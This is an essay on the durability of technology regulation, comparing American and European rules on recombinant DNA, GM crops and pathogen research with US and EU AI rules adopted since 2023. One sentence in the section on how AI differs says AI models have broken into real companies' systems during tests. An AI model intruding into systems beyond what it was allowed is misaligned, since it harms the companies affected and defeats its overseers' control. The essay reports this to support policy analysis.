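The United States and Western Europe began regulating genetic engineering in the 1970s with similar rules, which scientists had largely written. American regulation stayed mostly with specialists. In Europe, voters turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, and governments stopped approving new GM crops for more than five years. Comparing the two is a better test of the effect of public attention than nuclear power is, because the technology and the first rules were nearly the same in both places.

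### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object, fearing that the combined DNA could end up in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson recounts the call and what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its first rules on such experiments.

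Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes, one kind gave bacteria types of drug resistance they lacked. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

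About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work with precautions. They wanted experiments that might be more dangerous to use more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) calls the risks "hypothetical" because there were no known cases of the experiments harming anyone. NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of security from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. The guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, so a company paying for its own experiments could ignore them.

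European scientists took part from the start. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his plans and about 80 people discussed the hazards. The European Molecular Biology Organization set up its own advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1975, and most Western European governments adopted versions of the American or British guidelines.

### The Cambridge moratorium

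The first serious public challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council held a televised hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Time's *Doomsday* reported that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

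In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of security (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*). It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and asked a board of residents to recommend a policy. Cambridge Day reports that the members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and that none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed that the research should continue under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines.

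The council accepted most of the board's proposals in February 1977, according to Dalton's contemporary report, *City Council Approves DNA Research*. *Time* considered the new standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. But the ordinance had the force of law, and it covered companies as well as universities. It was still in force in 2022, with amendments from 1993, according to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) on the health department's website.

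Biotechnology companies came to Cambridge despite the ordinance. Biogen, one of the first such firms, opened laboratories there in 1982, and the city now has one of the world's largest biotechnology clusters. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of these companies without the ordinance, though some people credit it because companies knew in advance what the city would require. The ordinance was a response to public alarm, and it lasted for decades, probably because it burdened laboratories so little that they had no reason to fight it.

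### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen recombinant DNA bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, including research in companies. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to regulate it, and he wanted to limit stricter local rules. North Dakota State University's *The Recombinant DNA Debate* describes a law as seeming imminent at first, but Congress passed none of the bills.

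Scientists were the main opponents, and the American Society for Microbiology organised much of their lobbying. They had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic even with foreign genes in it. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn.

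Like the Dutch managers in Culpepper's account, the scientists had an advantage because legislators relied for advice on the people they wanted to regulate. But here the advice has held up well, since decades of experiments have not produced the epidemic that people feared. The outcome in Cambridge may also have weakened the case for a federal statute. Some scientists had wanted one to prevent a patchwork of local bans, and they needed it less once the best-known local revolt ended in a mild ordinance.

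NIH meanwhile relaxed its guidelines and added members of the public to the committee that advised on them. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed only the lowest level of security or were exempt. The requirements fell without a vote in Congress, which one could call erosion, but the guidelines kept their original purpose. The Asilomar scientists had matched precautions to presumed risk and expected the precautions to change as they learned more.

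NIH is now replacing them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and cut requirements for low-risk research.

### Why the Coordinated Framework lasted

The guidelines dealt with laboratories, but by 1983 researchers wanted to test modified organisms outdoors. Scientists at the University of California had altered a bacterium to protect potato plants from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. The first legal releases did not take place until 1987.

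The Reagan administration wanted to reassure the public without asking Congress for a new law. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among three agencies under laws they already enforced. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency would oversee pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would oversee plants that might be pests. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was made.

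Public worry about field tests faded, but the framework is still the basis of American policy after 40 years, largely because it relies on older statutes. Farmers want the government to control plant pests, and drug companies need official approval to sell their products, so these laws had defenders who cared little about genetic engineering. The agencies already had staff and budgets. An opponent could not abolish the whole system by repealing one act or cutting one agency's budget.

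The industry also found regulation useful. According to a 2001 investigation by the New York Times, executives of the seed and chemical company Monsanto visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation, because they thought people would trust the products more if the government had checked them. By 2014 farmers were planting GM varieties on more than 90% of American soya and maize land, which made returning to the earlier position almost unthinkable.

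The framework also lasted because it required little of companies. Since 1992, consulting the Food and Drug Administration has been voluntary for makers of most GM foods, although nearly all have done so. A testing law that let AI developers decide whether to submit a model might last just as long.

Old statutes can also fit new products badly. The Department of Agriculture's authority over a modified plant usually depended on whether the developer had used material from a plant pest. Many developers had, because they used a soil bacterium that infects plants to insert the new genes. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-resistant grass because its developer had inserted the genes with a "gene gun" and used no pest material. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Regulation had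 come to depend on the method used, although the framework was meant to disregard method and nobody had amended the law.

### The Agriculture Department's vacated rule

The department spent nearly 15 years proposing new rules before it completed a revision in 2020, as Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025) describes. The new rule exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced. At least 99 plants had received exemptions by late 2024, according to Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*.

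Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, struck the rule down. The department had said for over a decade that it should also use its powers over noxious weeds, because of specific dangers it had identified. Its final rule did not use those powers or mention those dangers. Donato also found that the department had ignored scientific evidence against its reason for exempting the 99 plants.

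The ruling applied only to the future, so exemptions and permits that the department had already issued stayed valid (APHIS (2024)). On 19 December the department's plant health agency returned to its pre-2020 rules and dropped the exemptions for new plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

Few voters can have known about the case, yet small groups with good lawyers reversed a change that the industry wanted, using the agency's own earlier proposals as evidence. This gives some reason to doubt that rules that get little public attention are defenceless. Courts can overturn such changes when an agency has to issue a formal rule and explain it, but they could not have reviewed Senator Domenici's threat to the nuclear regulator's budget in 1998. The protection was also limited, because the department could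 adopt similar exemptions again with better reasons, and the restored rules still had the gap that let the grass and the mushroom through.

### Europe's revolt

In April 1990 the European Community adopted a law specifically for genetically modified organisms, Directive 90/220, which required approval before anyone released one into the environment or sold it. Unlike the American framework, the directive covered organisms because of how they were made. A company applied to one country, and the other governments could object. If they did, the decision went to the European Commission and a committee of national representatives. Any government could also temporarily ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product was dangerous.

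Hardly any voters noticed the directive in 1990, but it gave national governments several ways to block a crop if voters objected, as they soon did. On 20 March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, British ministers announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. That autumn the first American shipments of GM soya arrived in Europe, mixed with ordinary beans.

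The same kinds of officials and experts who had been wrong about beef were now telling people that the new soya was safe, though BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. In January 1997 the Commission approved a GM maize despite opposition from most national governments, and within weeks Austria and Luxembourg had banned it. Environmental groups campaigned against GM food throughout Western Europe, and British newspapers began calling it "Frankenstein food".

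Shoppers had not always objected to genetically modified (GM) food. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée labelled as genetically modified, at a lower price than ordinary purée, and it sold well. By 1999 they had withdrawn it, and most large British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, found that opposition to GM food among British respondents with an opinion rose from about a third in 1996 to about half in 1999. In its 2001 survey, 95% of people in the EU wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 71% did not want GM food at all. In 2010, 23% agreed that Europe should encourage the development of GM food and 61% disagreed.

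### The moratorium and the laws of 2003

The Commission approved its last GM product under the directive in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. With enough votes on their side, they could prevent a decision indefinitely. The EU never enacted a moratorium, and Directive 90/220 still provided for approvals, so public pressure had changed the law's effect without changing its text. The nuclear regulator's loosening happened in much the same way, but out of public view.

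The EU replaced the directive in 2001 and passed two regulations in September 2003 that met most of the five governments' demands. Food companies had to label any product made from a GM ingredient, including oils in which no modified DNA could be found. The only exception was for accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. Companies also had to keep records so that officials could trace GM ingredients through the supply chain. In May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn and ended the moratorium. Two years later a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

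Few GM crops reached European fields even then. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation without having to show that a crop was dangerous, and 17 of its 28 members did so for all or most of their territory. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown on a large scale, mostly in Spain. But farmers feed their animals large quantities of imported GM soya, and the meat, milk and eggs need no GM label. The public revolt was much more effective against food that shoppers could see was GM.

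### Europe after the alarm

By the 2010s GM food had fallen out of the headlines. Eurobarometer data on its salience need careful reading, for the same reason as polls on AI. In 2010, respondents rated each danger separately, and 66% were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, they could choose up to five concerns from a list of 15, and 27% chose GM ingredients. The change in the question certainly explains some of that drop.

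The rules stayed strict as public attention declined. Supermarkets had built product lines around avoiding GM ingredients, organic farmers had rules against using them, and green parties had made the subject part of their identity. These groups defended the laws regardless of voters' current mood. In July 2018 the EU's highest court extended the rules to plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

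That ruling started the process that has now loosened the rules. The European Commission's study of the newer methods dates from April 2021, and its proposal for a separate law from July 2023. Parliament and the national governments adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It covers plants altered by changes within their own DNA or by genes taken from plants they could breed with. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides these plants into two categories.

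The first category covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the EU's GM laws, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Plants in the second category still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The American department had used much the same test as the EU's first category for the exemptions that Donato struck down.

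Opponents won some concessions. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce insecticide cannot enter the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports safeguards for farmers who want to save and replant seed. The law does not cover farm animals or microbes, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026). Critics still accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders, in a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026).

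The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on how officials will verify a plant's category, and it asked for evidence on them in August. The EU took more than 20 years after the moratorium ended to loosen its strict system, and did so only for some plants.

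### Vermont's four weeks

American voters never revolted on the European scale, though most wanted GM food to be labelled. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% said foods with GM ingredients should carry a label. That year, William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked people what was missing from food labels, and only 7% mentioned genetic modification. When asked directly whether GM food should have to be labelled, 73% agreed. AI rules also have broad support but low salience.

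Campaigners tried ballot measures first. California's failed in 2012 by about three percentage points, after food and seed companies spent about $46 million opposing it and supporters spent about $9 million. Washington State voters rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon's lost in 2014 by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws, but neither would take effect until enough other states passed similar laws.

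In May 2014 Vermont enacted a law requiring most GM food sold in the state to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering", or something very close, from 1 July 2016. Violators faced fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, which represented large food companies, sued to stop the law. In April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

The association and its allies, including Monsanto and the main farm lobby, were already asking Congress to override state labelling laws. They argued that companies could not run separate packaging and supply chains for each state, and that a label would look like a warning about food that regulators considered safe. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have blocked state laws and left labelling voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016.

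By then Vermont's deadline was changing companies' behaviour. Campbell Soup had backed a compulsory national label in January, and General Mills, Mars and Kellogg announced that they would label products across the country. For a food company, one package for all 50 states was simpler than a special one for Vermont's 625,000 people. Vermont had in effect set a national rule, though only while companies faced the threat of its fines.

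Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then agreed on a compromise bill that required companies to disclose GM ingredients but gave them several ways to do it. Part of the organic food industry supported the bill, which let certified organic products be sold as free of GM ingredients without further proof. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, and it immediately displaced state labelling laws, including Vermont's, which had been in force for four weeks.

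The federal law was weaker in most respects:

| | Vermont's law | Federal law and the rule that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Form of disclosure | Words on the package | Words, a symbol, a code to scan with a phone, or a text message |
| Term used | "Genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered" |
| Refined sugar and oil from GM crops | Label required | None if tests found no modified DNA |
| Limit for accidental traces | 0.9% of the product | 5% of an ingredient |
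| Penalty | Up to $1,000 a day for each product | No federal fines |

Congress gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the detailed rule. The department finished in December 2018, and disclosure became compulsory in January 2022. For almost five and a half years after Obama signed the law, no American company had to tell shoppers anything about GM ingredients. In 2017, a study that Congress had required found that 85% of participants had technical trouble with the phone codes. In October 2025, nine years after Obama signed the law, a federal appeals court restored part of what the campaigners' original law had required by ruling that the department was wrong to exclude highly refined foods as a class.

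The national law brought some disclosure to the 47 states that had passed no labelling law, so consumers outside New England arguably gained. But the companies that asked for it mainly wanted to get rid of Vermont's version, and they accepted a federal requirement because it was easier to comply with. Stabenow won re-election in 2018, and there is little sign that any of the bill's supporters lost a seat over it. The technology industry has made a similar request about state AI laws.

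### Rules for research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 researchers with NIH funding reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Such work, now called gain-of-function research, gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Supporters think it can help scientists prepare vaccines for viruses that may evolve naturally, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

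No single federal law covers the safety of such research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out. Presidents have instead governed it mainly through conditions on federal grants:

| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Affected 18 projects on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, 7 of which later received exemptions |
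| 2017 | White House guidance and a health department framework | Allowed funding again, after a special review |
| May 2024 | A single policy for two overlapping kinds of research | Due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Halted funding for "dangerous" research and ordered a new policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | The new policy | Bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

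The figures for 2014 come from the Congressional Research Service (2025). Its longer report, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), adds that only the health department developed a review process under the 2017 guidance. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. So a policy can lapse in practice if agencies don't carry it out, and outsiders may struggle to notice.

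Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy when President Trump cancelled it the day before it was due to start. In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he blamed the Biden administration for insufficient oversight. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, so for over a year after the order institutions did not know what the new rules would be.

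The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires an independent board to review any project that might qualify as dangerous before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition. The American Society for Microbiology, which had lobbied against the 1977 bills, objected that the definitions were too broad and would hinder responses to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

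A future president could replace this policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one, and officials must review it at least every four years. According to a footnote, only a statute could stop all such research, because the policy does not bind laboratories without federal funding. In June 2025, Representative Tim Burchett introduced the *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to give the order the force of law. Federal policy on companies that make DNA to order has the same gap, since it reaches only government-funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*.

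The rules on possessing dangerous germs and toxins have been much more stable. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed a law that required laboratories to register if they held any of the agents on a list, with criminal penalties. The 2026 policy leaves that programme in place. The programme has a narrower task, because it covers possession of listed agents rather than all risky experiments. But the same laboratories have worked under one statute since 2002, while the policy on gain-of-function research has changed four times.

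The 2017 framework relaxed a pause, but the 2026 policy is stricter on its face than anything before it. Whether the rules get looser or stricter, replacing them frequently gives institutions less reason to train staff and build review systems, because the new rules may not survive the next election.

### How the fragility argument fares

The argument that laws made in quiet times will erode depends on voters not punishing legislators who weaken them. That was true of Vermont's labels, but Europe shows that it can change. Officials there made Directive 90/220 with almost no public attention, and within a decade governments were afraid to approve a crop, partly because of a failure in another field, beef safety. A legislator therefore can't predict whether voters will ever care about AI testing from the record of AI alone.

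Opponents had concentrated stakes in every case, but they did not always win or keep trying. Grocery manufacturers fought labelling in the states, the courts and Congress for four years. In Europe, by contrast, BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU the next year. A strict rule can outlast its opponents if they find an easier market. Scientists kept Congress from regulating recombinant DNA in 1978 but could not stop the ban on gain-of-function funding in 2026, when the president opposed them.

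The premise that officials' attention fades has less support. NIH has maintained its guidelines for 50 years, and the Agriculture Department worked on one revision for nearly 15 years. Officials were also very interested in gain-of-function research, and each new team wrote its own policy on it.

The last premise is that laws are easy to weaken, but this depends mostly on the law's form. A president can replace a grant policy by signing an order, but an agency needs years to replace a rule and may then lose in court. Changing just part of the EU's GM laws required agreement between Parliament and most national governments, which took almost three years. The federal government can override a state law even if the law's supporters control every veto point in their own capital.

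### Where AI is different

NIH could govern the early experiments because it funded them. The government could attach similar conditions to privately funded AI models only when it buys them.

The old statutes behind the Coordinated Framework also suit AI less well than biotechnology. Existing agencies can regulate an AI system that diagnoses patients or approves loans, but none has an established duty to check a general-purpose model before release. A model that helps break into computers may not fall under any agency's authority until someone has used it to do so.

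The worst fears about recombinant DNA did not come true, which gave NIH a good reason to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s. The evidence on AI is moving in a different direction. AI models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests, and newer models are more capable. To justify a similar loosening for AI, regulators would need results like those from Falmouth, which they don't have.

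European shoppers could refuse to buy GM food, and supermarkets responded within months, well before the law changed. People can stop using a chatbot, but they can't see whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities, and an accident could harm people who never used it. Labels helped Europeans identify GM food, and published test results could similarly help organisations decide which AI models to buy.

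## What has happened to AI rules since 2023

AI rules are much younger than those for nuclear power and biotechnology, but governments have already revoked, delayed or rewritten several of them. The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026. Pollsters have rarely asked about particular AI laws, so the salience column is a rough judgement based on general polls and on who took part in each dispute.

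| Instrument | Main requirement | Main backers | Salience among voters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers report safety tests of the largest models | White House | Low | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2024 | Precautions against discrimination by AI in jobs, loans and housing | State Democrats, consumer groups | Low | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it before it took effect |
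| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and a way to shut down the largest models | State legislators, safety groups | Low, despite heavy press coverage | The governor vetoed it |
| EU AI Act, 2024: general-purpose models | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | European Commission and Parliament | Low | Kept |
| EU AI Act, 2024: "high-risk" uses | Checks on AI in hiring, credit, education and policing | European Commission and Parliament | Low | Delayed to December 2027 or later |
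| UK bill on powerful models, promised in 2024 | Binding duties on a few developers | Labour government | Low | Never introduced |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | States stop enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Technology companies, Republican leaders | Low, but high among state officials | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | State legislators, safety groups, Anthropic | Low | Kept |
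| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | State legislators, safety groups | Low | Weakened at signing, starts in January 2027 |
| Trump's order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal agencies challenge state laws | White House, technology companies | Low | Kept |
| Trump's order on advanced models, June 2026 | Developers may give the government early access | White House | Low | Kept |
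| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors, by agreement | White House, six companies | Low to moderate | Kept, first deadline not yet reached |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits and incident reports, with limits on state laws | Members of both parties | Low | Not passed |

### Executive orders and voluntary agreements

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found.

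Officials and specialists wrote the order with little sign of demand from voters. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it. If the rule had been final, Trump's officials would have needed a formal process to remove it, and opponents could have sued, as they did over the Agriculture Department's rule on genetically modified plants.

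Parts of Biden's policy outlasted the order. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up in late 2023 but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers. The 10²⁶ threshold now appears in state law. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in older policies.

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for developers to share certain models with the government before release, so that officials could assess dangers to national security and cybersecurity. The government might learn more from a model itself than from the reports Biden required, but developers can refuse to take part. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), an article excerpted by Senator Warren's office, reported that barely a day after the order, the industry was lobbying Congress harder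 for relief from state laws.

Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the summer's security incidents and five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

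The accord is voluntary, and companies have kept such promises unevenly. In 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety, first from seven companies and later from more. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on public evidence. The average score was just over half, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no right to check. Outside auditors could improve on this if they publish their findings.

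### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor each year. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with help from AI safety groups, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it.

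California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, even if companies used them only for low-risk tasks. The veto carried little electoral risk for Newsom, since few voters would have chosen a governor because of the bill and he couldn't run for a third term.

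Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Center Forward (2026), a policy organisation, describes it as requiring developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly when Newsom signed it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

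SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published safety frameworks but lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law's protection could therefore weaken without legislators or officials doing anything. Because the changes must be published, reporters and researchers could notice them more easily than the quiet budget cuts and missed inspections that have weakened other laws.

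The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Large developers under the law have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Enforcement depends on the state attorney general. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

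New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

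New York kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York has at least a few officials whose main job is to apply the law.

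Other states have considered going further. In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which would add independent audits. Early versions of a Virginia bill would have created a licensing system for AI auditors, but the version that became law only requires a state commission to study the idea. Many proposals lose their strongest provisions before they are enacted, so the loss doesn't count as erosion of a law.

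### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act covered many more organisations than SB 53. It applied to companies that developed or used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' effects and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but published a letter explaining his reservations and urging legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

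Technology companies, local businesses and public institutions kept asking for changes before the law was due to take effect. Consumer groups and unions defended the law, but the two sides could not agree on who should be liable when an AI system discriminated. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In the spring of 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, that relies more on notices and explanations.

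The original duties were repealed before anyone had to comply with them, so companies had not yet paid for the systems they would have needed, and repeal saved them the full cost. The delay in 2025 gave opponents another legislative session to win a replacement, just as the eight-year wait before the tax on employer health plans was due to start gave its opponents time to organise.

Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's AI law even though the state had already repealed it. Trump's order of December 2025 had also named the law. Federal pressure may have hastened the rewrite, but Polis had asked for changes well before Trump returned to office.

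### Congress and preemption

Congress has passed very little AI regulation since 2023. Its clearest success was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed another bill that would let victims of such images sue (Axios, *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, 2026). Both measures address a specific harm to identifiable people, and legislators can easily explain them to voters.

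Much more of the debate was about preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Technology companies and investors supported the moratorium, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American development and help China.

The bill used a special budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate but limited the bill to budgetary matters. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

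### What the 99 to 1 vote means

Senators were less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, the moratorium was clearly going to fail, and voting to keep it would have annoyed its opponents without saving it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote would probably have been much closer if the compromise had held.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to drop it. Blackburn also wanted to protect a Tennessee law prohibiting unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices. These officials knew which laws and powers they stood to lose, so they had a reason to act even if no voters were paying attention.

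Senators also had reason to be careful about latent opinion. Opponents of the moratorium talked about children and victims of deepfakes, subjects that voters would immediately understand in an advertisement. Senators had to cast a separate recorded vote on the moratorium, the most dangerous kind of vote for a legislator under Arnold's theory.

A second attempt in December 2025 helps to separate the two explanations. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members could have supported the whole bill without casting a separate vote against state AI laws. But *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026* (Areas Munhoz and Brody, 2025) describes how a large bipartisan coalition reassembled and defeated him. This suggests that organised pressure mattered more than fear of one traceable vote.

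The two bills are not fully comparable, because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and the budget bill did not. The two explanations also overlap, since governors and attorneys general face elections themselves and could have told their voters what a senator had done. Most likely, pressure from organised opponents decided the outcome, and public opinion made their threats credible.

### Preemption after the vote

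The White House then tried to act without Congress. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an order on state AI laws a month later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order set up a Justice Department group to challenge state laws in court. It also directed officials to identify states with burdensome laws, consider withholding some broadband money from them, and recommend legislation to Congress.

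A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the result depends on courts and agencies. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI and state laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that companies could face federal action for deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" an AI model's answers to comply with state laws. A company could then risk a penalty whether or not it followed state law.

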